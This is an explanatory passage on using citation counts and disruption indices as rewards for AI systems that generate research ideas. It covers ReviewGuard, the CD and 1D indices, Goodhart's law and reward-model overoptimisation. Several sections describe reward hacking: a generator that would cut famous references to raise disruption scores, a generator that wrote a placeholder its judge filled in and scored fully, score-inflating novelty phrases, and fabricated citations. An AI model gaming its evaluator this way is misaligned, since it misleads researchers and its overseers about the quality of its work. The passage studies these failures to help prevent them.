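Rasool and colleagues' ReviewGuard has no such head start, because it reads only the title, the abstract and the opening of the paper. The model first learned to write reviews and ratings from 16,861 machine-learning papers. It then trained on the citation counts of 5,567 accepted papers. If a paper has c citations and the model gives it a rating r from 1 to 10, then:

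target = min(10, c/5)

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |r − target|, plus 4 if c is above 150 and r is at least 7

Rasool and colleagues also keep the reward between 1 and 14. A paper with 20 citations has a target of 4, so rating it 6 earns:

10 − 1.8 × 2 = 6.4

A paper with 200 citations has the maximum target of 10. Rating it 7 earns:

10 − 1.8 × 3 + 4 = 8.6

Rating the second paper 6 would have earned only 2.8, because the model would have been further from the target and lost the bonus. The bonus therefore strongly encourages ratings of 7 or more for very highly cited papers, but it doesn't teach the model to distinguish among successful papers. A paper with 50 citations and one with 5,000 both have a target of 10, so a rating of 10 earns the highest reward for either.

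The targets are also not adjusted for paper age, although the citation counts are all from December 2025 and the papers date back to 2018. The model may therefore learn to undervalue recent topics.

ReviewGuard's correlation of 0.776 with raw citations, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers, comes from the 1,000 most cited of the 2,365 rejected papers in the test. An editor couldn't select that group in advance, because doing so requires knowing the citations ReviewGuard is supposed to predict. The correlation was 0.612 across all 2,365 papers. Rasool and colleagues also report 0.79 for a random fifth of them, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure. The comparison also puts the human reviewers at a disadvantage, since conferences had rejected every paper in the test, often because of low ratings from these same reviewers.

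ReviewGuard was less successful at identifying hits, which Rasool and colleagues defined as the 211 papers with at least 29 citations. It gave 20 of these (9.5 per cent) a rating of 7 or more, while human reviewers rated three (1.4 per cent) that highly. ReviewGuard ranked papers reasonably well, but its ratings fell within a narrow range. Among the 1,000 most cited papers, the top hundred averaged 214 citations and a rating of 6.48, while the bottom hundred averaged about six citations and a rating of 5.37.

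On the same 1,000 papers, ReviewGuard classified 80.2 per cent correctly as hits or non-hits, but labelling every paper a non-hit would have scored 78.9 per cent. These figures imply that it flagged about 27 papers as hits, of which 20 were. That is a good success rate for a strict threshold, but the test left out the 1,365 least cited papers, and flagging any of those would have been a false alarm. In a separate test on 91 rejected papers, 20 of which were hits, three of ReviewGuard's nine highest-rated papers were hits, compared with an average of two for random selection. Rasool and colleagues recommend the score only as an optional aid to editors, partly because they fear that papers with low scores would become less visible and so attract fewer citations.

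### What authors know about their own papers

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers and models can't learn from the text. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers with several submissions to ICML 2023, a large machine-learning conference, to rank their own papers just after the deadline. Ranking discourages inflated claims because an author who moves one paper up must move another down. The researchers ranked 2,592 submissions by 1,342 authors, and Su and colleagues found usable citation records for 1,527 of those submissions.

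Over 16 months, the papers that authors ranked highest among their own averaged 20 citations, twice as many as the ones they ranked lowest. Among accepted papers, the averages were 27.4 and 13.8. When Su and colleagues instead compared the papers by each author that reviewers scored highest and lowest, the averages were 25.6 and 17.6, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Most of the advantage came from a few very successful papers. The median accepted paper had 8 citations if its author had ranked it first and 6 if its author had ranked it last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author, but five had been ranked last by an author. Authors' rankings can therefore considerably improve the odds of finding a hit, although only 4.18 per cent of top-ranked papers passed 100 citations.

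Authors may also have promoted their favourite papers more. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after removing self-citations. They also point out that the gap was already present in the two months after the conference opened, too soon for publicity there to have led to new papers. But the average preprint had been public since March, more than four months before the conference, so authors had time to promote their work earlier.

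Conferences can use these rankings without waiting for citations. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) tests a method that adjusts reviewers' scores until they agree with an author's ranking. If an author prefers paper A to paper B but reviewers give them 5 and 6, the method would move both to 5.5. A developer could also use the rankings as preference pairs. The pairs would reflect what authors knew at the time and would be ready as soon as the papers were.

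### Work that a hit label teaches a model to reject

Some papers, which bibliometricians call sleeping beauties, attract little notice for years and then become important. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) describes an earlier scheme that measured how long a paper went largely unnoticed, how few citations it got during that time, and how many it got in the four years after that period ended. The study introduces a single score for delayed recognition, the beauty coefficient. It finds that citation models of the time could not predict such cases, and that the most extreme ones became important in disciplines other than their own. A model trained on short-term hits would learn to reject such papers.

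Extreme cases of delayed recognition are too rare to make many labels wrong. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) notes that well-cited papers commonly receive most of their credit within three to five years. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) finds that the longer a paper has gone with few or no citations, the less likely it is to start attracting them, and that this chance falls rapidly. But the same study finds a continuous range from mild to extreme delays, and a delay of a few years is enough to change a label based on early citations. Bornmann cites evidence that short windows are especially inaccurate for highly cited papers, which tend to keep gathering citations for longer.

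A short citation window is especially likely to undervalue novel work. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) measured novelty by whether a paper's references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. They found that highly novel papers were more likely to reach the top 1 per cent in the long run but less likely to be among the most cited over a short window. *International Research Collaboration* (2018) summarises related findings from 2017 that more novel papers were more likely to be either big hits or ignored, and that highly novel ones tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors. Journal tiers would therefore not correct the bias of a short citation window. However, over the eight-year window used by Uzzi and colleagues, the most successful group of papers included unusual combinations, so hit labels don't penalise all novelty.

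How a developer uses the label matters as well. Suppose one idea will certainly get 25 citations, while another has a 70 per cent chance of getting 15 and a 30 per cent chance of getting 200. The second idea has an expected count of 70.5, nearly three times that of the first. Under ReviewGuard's reward, the best rating for the safe idea is 5. For the risky idea, the expected rewards for ratings of 3 and 10 are:

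rating of 3: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3

rating of 10: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 14 = 4.9

The model does best by rating the risky idea 3, below the safe one. A rating of 10 would score better only if the chance of 200 citations exceeded about 41 per cent, and very few ideas are that promising. This reward trains a model to reject risky ideas, even though they can be worth more on average.

A yes-or-no hit label can produce the opposite error. If a developer ranks ideas by their predicted chance of becoming a hit, the risky idea comes far above the safe one, which has no chance of reaching the top. But the label treats a paper just below the cut-off the same as one that nobody cites, so the model would learn to reject dependable work, such as a technique that a small community uses for decades. Theory may also do badly if hits depend on raw citation counts. ReviewGuard gave a score of 7 or more to 7.9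 per cent of highly cited theory papers, compared with 12.1 per cent of those in language research.

Developers could reward predictions of a paper's average outcome instead of its most likely one, which would help papers with a small chance of becoming hits. They could also count citations over a longer period, which would help novel work and papers that gain recognition slowly. But with a fifteen-year window, the newest machine-learning papers available for training today would date from 2011, six years before the design behind current language models appeared.

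## Do disruption indices measure disruption?

A hit label shows that many researchers cited a paper, but not whether they continued the same line of research or left it for a new one. A model trained on such labels could learn that the most reliable way to produce a hit is to add something useful to a popular topic. Disruption indices appeal to people with this concern because the indices measure whether later authors still cite the older work a paper built on.

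Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the first disruption index in 2017, for patents. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) reports that Funk and Owen-Smith thought citation counts could not distinguish inventions that reinforce the status quo from those that "challenge the existing order". Wu, Wang and Evans applied the index to scientific papers in 2019.

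### How the index works

The CD index sorts later papers into three groups. Let n_i be the number that cite the paper in question but none of its references, n_j the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and n_k the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. Then:

CD = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Scores run from −1, for work that consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that displaces it. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) illustrates the difference with two Nobel-winning papers, each cited over a hundred times within five years. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 and replaced earlier models. Kohn and Sham's paper on calculating the structure of electrons scores −0.22 and built on existing theorems, which stayed relevant to the people who used the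 paper.

Suppose 20 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite it together with its references, and 70 cite only the references:

(20 − 10) / (20 + 10 + 70) = 0.10

Now suppose the authors had left most of their references off the list. The same 30 papers still cite theirs, but only two of them also cite a reference that remains on the list, and only eight other papers cite one of those references:

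(28 − 2) / (28 + 2 + 8) = 0.68

The score has risen from slightly to strongly disruptive, although the research is the same.

A larger third group also raises the negative scores of consolidating papers. It should lower them, as it does positive scores, because it means that more researchers cite a paper's references instead of the paper itself. Leibel and Bornmann show that a paper with n_i = 10 and n_j = 90 scores −0.80 if the third group is empty and −0.40 if it contains 100 papers. Problems like this have led researchers to propose many variants of the index.

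| Variant | What it changes |
|---|---|
| DI5 | A later paper counts towards n_j only if it cites at least five of the references |
| No-n_k version | Leaves out later papers that don't cite the paper itself |
| DI3% | Ignores the most highly cited 3 per cent of references |
| 1D | Scores the paper against each reference separately, then takes the average |
| Entity-based index | Follows expert-assigned medical subject headings through the citation network |

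*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that several definitions of disruption look equally defensible and may give different results. A developer who picks one therefore also chooses what the model will learn to label as disruptive.

### Tests against prizes and experts

Wu, Wang and Evans tested the index on 877 Nobel-winning papers. Their average score of 0.10 put them in the top 2 per cent of papers from the same period. Later tests reviewed by Leibel and Bornmann were less favourable. One compared 557 Nobel papers with other papers from the same journal issues and found almost identical averages, 0.236 and 0.239. Another compared 268 prize-winning papers with papers of the same year and similar citation counts, and the prize-winners scored significantly lower on DI5. Scores also depend on how long after publication they are measured and on the field. Nobel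 papers in medicine, for example, tend to look more consolidating than those in physics. Leibel and Bornmann call the Nobel evidence inconclusive.

Expert opinions on particular papers give a more specific test. *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?* (Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) used a service on which biologists and doctors recommend papers and tag them with their reasons. Eight of the tags should be associated with either high or low disruption. According to Leibel and Bornmann, the CD index had the expected association with five of these tags and DI5 with six. None of the five measures tested had the expected association with the tag "new finding".

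DI5 also did best in physics. *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness* (Bornmann and Tekles, 2020) examined 39 papers that the editors of *Physical Review Letters* had chosen as milestones. These papers scored about 0.24 higher than comparable papers on DI5 and 0.15 higher on the CD index.

Studies conflict on what kind of originality the scores reflect. In one survey, life scientists in Japan rated the originality of their own doctoral work. A measure related to the CD index rose with the theoretical originality they reported but not with the methodological originality. A study of highly cited classics found roughly the reverse, with higher disruption scores for new methods and lower scores for new theories.

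### The argument over 1D

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) proposed the 1D variant because the CD index depends on how many references a paper has. The more references a paper has, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it also cites one of them. In Huang and Xie's data, the average score turned negative at about 11 references, reached its lowest point at about 30 and then stayed near zero. The same pattern appeared when they shuffled citations at random. They argue that this explains the best-known finding from the index, that small teams disrupt and large teams develop, since large teams cite more. When they deleted references until teams of all sizes had reference lists of similar length, larger teams scored as more disruptive.

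Huang and Xie then tested both measures on six sets of recognised breakthroughs. The chance that a breakthrough outscored an ordinary paper ranged from 26 to 79 per cent on the CD index and from 94 to 98 per cent on 1D.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu also co-wrote the 2019 study. Their main example is a Nobel-winning experiment that made a Bose–Einstein condensate, a new state of matter, from sodium atoms soon after another group had made one from rubidium. Later authors usually cited the two papers together, so the CD index gives the sodium paper −0.55. But 1D gives it +0.61, because it also cites several less famous techniques that later authors seldom mention, and each of these counts as much in the average as the rubidium paper. Huang and Xie also define a version that weights references by their citations, which might answer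 part of this objection, but their tests on breakthroughs use equal weights.

Lin and colleagues examined 511 Nobel papers, of which 107 had negative CD scores, and 106 of those 107 had positive scores on 1D. Taking the absolute value of the CD index raised the chance that a Nobel paper outscored an ordinary one from 78 to 89 per cent. Nobel papers are unusually common at both ends of the CD scale, so a measure can get better at finding them when it no longer distinguishes disruption from consolidation.

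Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tried to settle the matter in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* by running the same tests on eight indices across 10.7 million papers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which an honoured paper outscored another paper. Guessing would give 50%.

| Honoured papers | CD index | DI5 | 1D | Citation count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 63.2 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 82.5 |
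| Lasker Awards | 30.5 | 75.2 | 90.0 | 96.9 |
| Nobel Prize | 53.2 | 86.8 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 62.1 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 98.5 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 24.8 | 80.5 | 91.1 | 98.7 |

Citation counts performed best in every row. Adding an index to them improved the result by at least 1 per cent only for the Turing Award, where the sample was 35 papers. 1D also gave review articles higher average disruption scores than original research, which is hard to defend because reviews mainly summarise earlier work.

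The CD index's 53 per cent for Nobel papers is far below the 73 and 78 per cent in the other two studies. Zhou and colleagues used only 63 Nobel papers, all from 1990 or later, and Leibel and Bornmann report that recent Nobel papers take longer to reach positive scores. That may explain part of the gap.

Zhou and colleagues admit that honoured papers are a poor standard for testing disruption indices. Prize-winning papers have very high citation counts, so a second measure can add little, and committees also honour work that consolidates earlier research. A fair test would need papers, famous or not, that experts had judged disruptive, and no large collection of that kind exists yet.

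### Is science becoming less disruptive?

The index became widely known when Park and colleagues used it to claim that science as a whole had become less disruptive. They calculated it for 25 million papers in Web of Science, using citations from the first five years after publication. Between 1945 and 2010 the average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew. Park and colleagues also found changes in language, such as fewer distinct words in titles, which they read as further signs of decline.

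Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, blamed missing data for the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, n_j and n_k are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. The Web of Science data included 972,161 papers with that score. A software bug had dropped them from the published histograms, but they were still in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared. They also checked 100 papers that another database, SciSciNet, listed without references, and found that 93 did have references. Such records became less common over time, so much of the apparent decline could reflect better record-keeping.

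Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answered that the problem was SciSciNet. It had nearly three times as many papers without references as their own data, partly because Holst and colleagues had kept editorials and news items. Web of Science included 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, and had correct references for 45 of those 48. Park and colleagues then added Holst's correction for missing references to their statistical model and still found that disruptiveness fell by 0.082, which is close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also objected to discarding every work without references, because some founding patents in biotechnology cite no earlier patents.

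*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to say that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. Holst's university in Brussels, VUB (2026), still says almost all of the decline disappears after correction, though it does not conclude that science is becoming more groundbreaking. Park's business school, INSEAD, calls the remaining decline large. The disagreement is partly about what counts as large. A fall of 0.082 is statistically clear, but it is less than a quarter of the uncorrected fall in either the social or the physical sciences.

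A separate objection would apply even to a perfect database. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that the growth of the literature pushes scores towards zero. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) makes this visible by rewriting the formula:

CD = [(n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j)] / (1 + R), where R = n_k / (n_i + n_j)

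The part in square brackets lies between −1 and 1, but R has no upper limit. In the first example, R is 70/30. If longer reference lists and a larger literature double n_k to 140, the score falls from 0.10 to 0.06, even though the citations to the paper haven't changed. Leaving out n_k doesn't fully solve the problem, because habits such as self-citation increase n_j.

The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that a reanalysis by Petersen and colleagues suggested that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replies that Petersen's 2025 study began in 1995, after the steepest decline, and excluded papers with fewer than ten references. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote this reply, which lists 105 studies of the question.

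A large majority of the 105 studies report a decline. Many use the CD index or a close variant, so they may share its faults. Others avoid citations and analyse the text of patents, the similarity of car models or recordings of Brazilian dance music. These are harder to dismiss, but most are not about scientific papers. Exceptions include a rise in AI research after 2014. Some decline in science is plausible, but the CD index can't reliably measure how large it is.

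Developers can pair papers from the same year so that any trend over time affects both equally. Missing references will still produce wrong labels, because a database may have a complete reference list for one paper and none for the other.

### Training on disruption

Even an accurate measure of disruption would leave out much good research. *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* (2026) argues that progress combines disruption and consolidation. The CD index gives Kohn and Sham's paper a score below zero. A model trained to prefer higher scores would learn to rank work like theirs below almost anything that later authors cite without also citing its references. SciTaste-Bench limits this problem by giving disruptiveness only a small weight.

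Disruption scores also take years to become available. Park and colleagues measured them five years after publication, and Leibel and Bornmann report a recommended minimum of three years, but the scores keep changing after that. Zhou and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of papers had a higher CD score ten years after publication than after five. A generator would therefore have to train against predicted scores, as it does with citations.

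Papers with few citations get extreme scores by chance. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) gives the example of a paper whose score depends on only three later papers. If two of them cite the paper but none of its references, and the third cites both, it scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. In a preference pair, this paper would rank above Kohn and Sham's.

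Disruption scores are noisy when a paper has few citations. Suppose each paper that cites it is equally likely to cite its references or not, and no other papers cite those references. The true score is then zero. With three citing papers, the measured score will be either 1 or −1 a quarter of the time, while with 300 it will typically be within about 0.06 of zero. Developers could require a minimum number of citations, but they would then lose the overlooked work that a disruption index might have helped them find.

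Gaps in database coverage add errors that more citations don't remove. *Dimensions* (2023), which calculated the index in the database of that name, found 13 million publications without references, which inflated the number of high scores. The errors also favour particular kinds of work. A paper that cites only books can score 1 if the database doesn't index books. In a Chinese social science index that generally doesn't count citations to English-language publications, 27.5 per cent of papers scored 1, compared with less than 2 per cent in four fields of Web of Science.

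Larrègue and Gingras reanalysed data from a study of scientists' ages and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive disruption scores, 57.5 and 56 per cent, while China had 26.9 per cent. They suggest that the index may reflect local referencing habits, such as citing national work instead of internationally known papers. A model trained on these scores could learn to associate disruption with topics that databases cover badly.

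The most serious problem arises when the system being trained also writes the reference list. Deleting a reference is much easier than attracting hundreds of citations. Leibel and Bornmann describe a reanalysis of the 2015 paper that introduced the beauty coefficient for sleeping beauties. Removing a single famous reference raised the paper's disruption score from −0.541 to −0.176, while removing less cited references made little or no difference. An AI system rewarded for disruption would therefore gain most by leaving out the predecessors that readers most need to know about.

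How soon a generator would learn this depends on the reward model's inputs. Scientific Judge doesn't receive reference lists, so a version trained on disruption labels couldn't reward a short one directly. Some citation predictors, including LLM4Impact, do receive them. A disruption predictor built that way would probably learn that papers with very short lists score higher, since Huang and Xie found that scores drop most steeply there as lists grow. Lin and colleagues dispute that the CD index depends consistently on list length. But in the studies that Leibel and Bornmann review, scores fell as lists grew among papers with fewer than ten references, the range a generator would enter by cutting its list.

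Changing the variant mostly changes the trick. A paper with only four references can never score below zero on DI5, because no later paper can cite five of them. On 1D, the way to raise a score is to add references. Lin and colleagues prove that a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can't produce a negative score, so obscure references pull the average up. Suppose a paper scores −0.6 against the one important work it builds on. If its authors add nine obscure references that each score 0.9, the average becomes:

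(−0.6 + 9 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.75

Requiring a minimum number of references helps against the crudest cheating, and Huang and Xie require at least five. A stronger defence is to calculate the score from references that the author doesn't control. One variant replaces a paper's own list with the references of every paper in the same journal and year, but its basic version failed to separate milestones from ordinary papers in two tests on physics journals. The entity-based index uses subject headings that experts assign, so an author can't edit them directly. Of five measures tested on *Science*'s breakthroughs of the year, only the two versions of this index scored those papers higher than similar ones. But the index only works on literature with medical subject headings, and neither version could identify Nobel and Lasker papers.

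## What happens when a citation metric is optimised?

Researchers can deliberately trim a reference list to raise a disruption score, but optimising a metric can also go wrong when nobody is trying to cheat. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

| What goes wrong | Their term | Citation example |
|---|---|---|
| High scores partly reflect luck | Regressional | A funder picks the most cited of 100 papers, which owes part of its lead to having come first in a mailing |
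| The usual relationship fails at extreme values | Extremal | More citations usually mean more use, but the very highest counts go to standard methods that people cite by routine |
| Raising the score leaves the cause of good work unchanged | Causal | A generator promises free software with every idea because careful teams tended to release software |
| People change their behaviour to raise their scores | Adversarial | An author buys citations |

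Each problem needs a different remedy. A developer can allow for luck by discounting high scores, and can avoid extreme values by stopping the optimisation early. Neither remedy helps if the generator has learned the wrong cause, because then even a small rise in the score brings no improvement. To deal with gaming, the developer needs checks that are harder to game than the metric.

### The best of a hundred ideas

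Luck is the easiest of these problems to calculate. Suppose a model writes 100 ideas and a developer keeps the one with the highest predicted citations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores also have a correlation of 0.4 with the ideas' real value, the expected value of the chosen idea is:

0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 standard deviation above the average idea

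The other 1.5 standard deviations of its score are error. The gain is still worth having, since an idea one standard deviation above average is better than 84 per cent of ideas. But the chosen idea has about a 14 per cent chance of being worse than average. A judge who could see real value would do as well by picking the best of only four ideas.

| Ideas to choose from | Score of the best | Expected value if the correlation is 0.4 | Expected value if it is 0.1 |
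|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 0.39 |

A correlation of 0.4 is probably too high. MIRAI, the citation predictor that Li and Jacobson trained, had a correlation of 0.62 with real citations. In the UK's research assessment, citations correlated most strongly with expert grades in chemistry, at 0.57. If the predictor carries information about quality only through citations, its correlation with quality is roughly 0.62 × 0.57, or 0.35. The same calculation for mathematics gives 0.22.

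Those figures also come from papers on many different topics, whereas a developer usually has to choose between ideas on one topic. Results from Kale and colleagues suggest that choosing within a topic is much harder. They trained a simple statistical model to sort papers into five citation grades using only the words in each paper's research goal. It was right 34.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing. Adding the words of the idea itself raised this only to 36.2 per cent. Their full reward model reached 48.0 per cent, but they do not report how well it does from the goal alone. If a predictor relies mostly on the research goal, it will have little basis for choosing between ideas that share the same goal, and the last column of the table may be more realistic.

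Li and Jacobson's own experiment shows the gap between a proposal's score and its value. MIRAI scored the selected proposal above an unselected one in all 300 trials, which was almost guaranteed, but GPT-5.4 preferred the selected proposal in fewer than half of them.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

In this arithmetic, choosing from more ideas never does harm, but Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) found that real optimisation can. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a large reward model in place of human judgment so that they could measure the true score cheaply. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against one of them, and kept checking the result with the large model. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

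They described the curves with two formulas. Let d be the distance that optimisation has moved the model's output from its starting point (technically, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the true score is:

choosing the best of n answers: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

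For the best of n answers, d² is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150, and falls to 0.81 for the best of 10,000. The small model's score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. A common precaution, penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, worked no better than stopping early. The models were small by today's standards, so the constants don't apply to current systems.

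Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) saw a similar decline in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) greatly reduced the problem by combining several reward models and relying on the lower scores. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that combining models helps but does not eliminate the problem, because the models make some of the same mistakes. Judges trained on the same citation records would probably share a preference for fashionable topics, so combining them would not remove it.

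In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward with no gain in real value, even while staying close to its starting point. The reward models they tested did not seem to have errors of that kind. Raw citation counts might have them, since a few papers receive hundreds of times more citations than the rest. Kale and colleagues limit the reward to between 0 and 5, and Tong and colleagues use the share of comparisons won, so both avoid this danger, although the true score can still peak and then fall under a limited reward.

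Nobody has published such a curve for a generator trained on citations. The main tests compare models before and after training, so they cannot show whether the ideas were better halfway through.

A related experiment shows how quickly a generator can find weaknesses in its judge. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose answers to research questions. A language model acted as the judge and rewarded any idea that matched the abstract of an accepted conference paper. Across more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions, some of the generator's ideas became very long, others vague, and others full of irrelevant detail. In one case, the generator wrote the placeholder "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the real abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched and awarded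 full marks.

Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with several models that debate each idea. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, 15 per cent of the single judge's rewards went to undeserving ideas, and the debating judges made no such errors. But the examples came from earlier training runs, and a generator trained against the new judges may learn tricks that the examples don't contain. The original trick would not work on Scientific Judge, which never sees a target abstract.

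### Scientists under the same pressure

Scientists have faced citation targets for much longer than language models have. From 2011, academics in Italy needed a national qualification for promotion, which in the sciences included thresholds for publications and citations. Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich (2019) found that the share of citations to Italian research that came from within Italy then rose relative to other large research countries. They thought the most likely explanation was that scientists were strategically citing themselves and their colleagues.

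Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Marco Seeber and colleagues (2019) followed 886 Italian scientists and reported a strong increase in self-citation among those with the most to gain, such as assistant and associate professors. Giovanni Abramo, Ciriaco Andrea D'Angelo and Leonardo Grilli (2021) studied more than 15,000 professors and allowed for changes in how much the professors published and with whom. They estimated that self-citation rates rose by an average of 9.5 per cent, which would take a rate of 20 per cent to about 22. The larger study is the better guide to typical behaviour. A change that small would rarely reverse a training label, although it would matter more in a field where a few people responded strongly.

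Buying citations has a more direct effect. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues posed as a fictional scientist and paid $300 for 50 citations from a citation mill, a business that places references to its customers' papers in other publications. At $6 each, buying nine citations for one of two papers tied at 20 would cost $54 and turn them into a pair that meets Tong and colleagues' training rules. This would work only if the developer's database counted the citing papers, and Google Scholar counts many that stricter databases leave out.

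Methods can also decline when everyone is honest. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath (2016) demonstrated this with a simulation in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*. Each simulated laboratory has a level of statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect, and a level of effort. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies:

false-positive rate = power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

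With power held at 0.8, reducing effort from 75 to 1 raises the false-positive rate from the conventional 5 per cent to 67 per cent. If one hypothesis in ten is true, the same reduction raises the share of positive findings that are false from 36 to 88 per cent.

Smaldino and McElreath simulated laboratories whose methods were more likely to be copied by new laboratories if they published more. Over many generations, effort fell to the minimum, though no laboratory chose to do worse science. Replication studies, with penalties for findings that failed to replicate, slowed the decline but did not stop it. The simulation rewarded publications, not citations, and assumed that careless work is faster. Reinforcement learning resembles it in one important respect, since it also reproduces whatever scored well, without any record of why.

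### Wording that raises AI scores

A scientist has to persuade a human evaluator to get a better score, but may only need to change the phrasing to get one from an AI evaluator. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined 99,245 journal articles from the UK's 2021 research assessment. They searched the abstracts for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty, such as "a novel mechanism", and found at least one in 17.5 per cent of the abstracts. ChatGPT had rated the articles on the assessment's four-star scale using only their titles and abstracts.

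Articles with a novelty phrase scored higher in all four broad areas of research, by between 0.080 stars (health and life sciences) and 0.106 stars (social sciences). The difference was mainly in originality. In health and life sciences, articles with these phrases scored 0.116 stars higher for originality but only 0.002 higher for rigour. Abstracts that made two or more kinds of novelty claim had the highest originality scores.

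Kousha and Thelwall stress that the phrases may not have caused the higher scores, because researchers whose work is original have good reason to call it new. They tried to separate the two explanations by comparing ChatGPT's ranking of each article with the average grade of the department that submitted it. In 33 of 34 fields, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases higher than the department's grades would suggest. But a department's average is weak evidence of any one article's quality, and the assessors' grades for individual articles no longer exist.

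Experiments that change only the wording give better evidence of cause. Kousha and Thelwall describe a study by Kaneko (2026) of 640 manuscripts that conferences had not accepted. Kaneko repeatedly paraphrased each abstract, using a language model's review scores as feedback and trying to preserve the meaning. Three language models then rated the full papers higher, although only the abstracts had changed. In another study, language models rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their novelty claims bolder or more cautious. Bolder versions generally scored higher and cautious ones lower, but the effect varied between the five AI reviewers. Most of these papers are about machine learning, so the effect may differ in other fields.

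Training can magnify a difference of a tenth of a star. In Tong and colleagues' method, a judge compares eight ideas for the same starting paper in pairs. Suppose all eight are equally good, but one uses a phrase that the judge slightly but consistently favours. That idea wins all seven of its comparisons and earns the maximum reward of 1, the same as if it were far better than the rest. Nobody has tested whether Scientific Judge favours novelty phrases, though a developer could easily do so by adding them to existing abstracts.

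References are another surface cue. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two AI-written answers to a scientific question. Four language models then judged the same pairs. When one answer's sources were more varied by one standard deviation, the researchers were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, and the models were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. The researchers could open the sources, whereas the models saw only the citations. In a smaller set of comparisons, people also marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list.

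The researchers preferred answers with fewer citations in total, and one of the four models, trained specifically as a judge, penalised long lists much more heavily than the researchers did. This matters for interpreting a finding about models that invent references, from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026). Naboulsi built a deliberately naive evaluator that was given only surface features of citations and did not check whether the cited works existed. It rated answers from models that had been through further training above those from the original models 86 per cent of the time, chiefly because the further-trained models cited more.

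Those further-trained models also had a much higher fabrication rate, at 56.7 per cent compared with 4.8 per cent for the originals. Naboulsi's answer to whether training rewards taught them to fabricate is "possibly, but not proven". The same results could occur if the models were simply following a request for sources, and a test would have to change the reward during training. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that real judges are less influenced by quantity than the naive judge.

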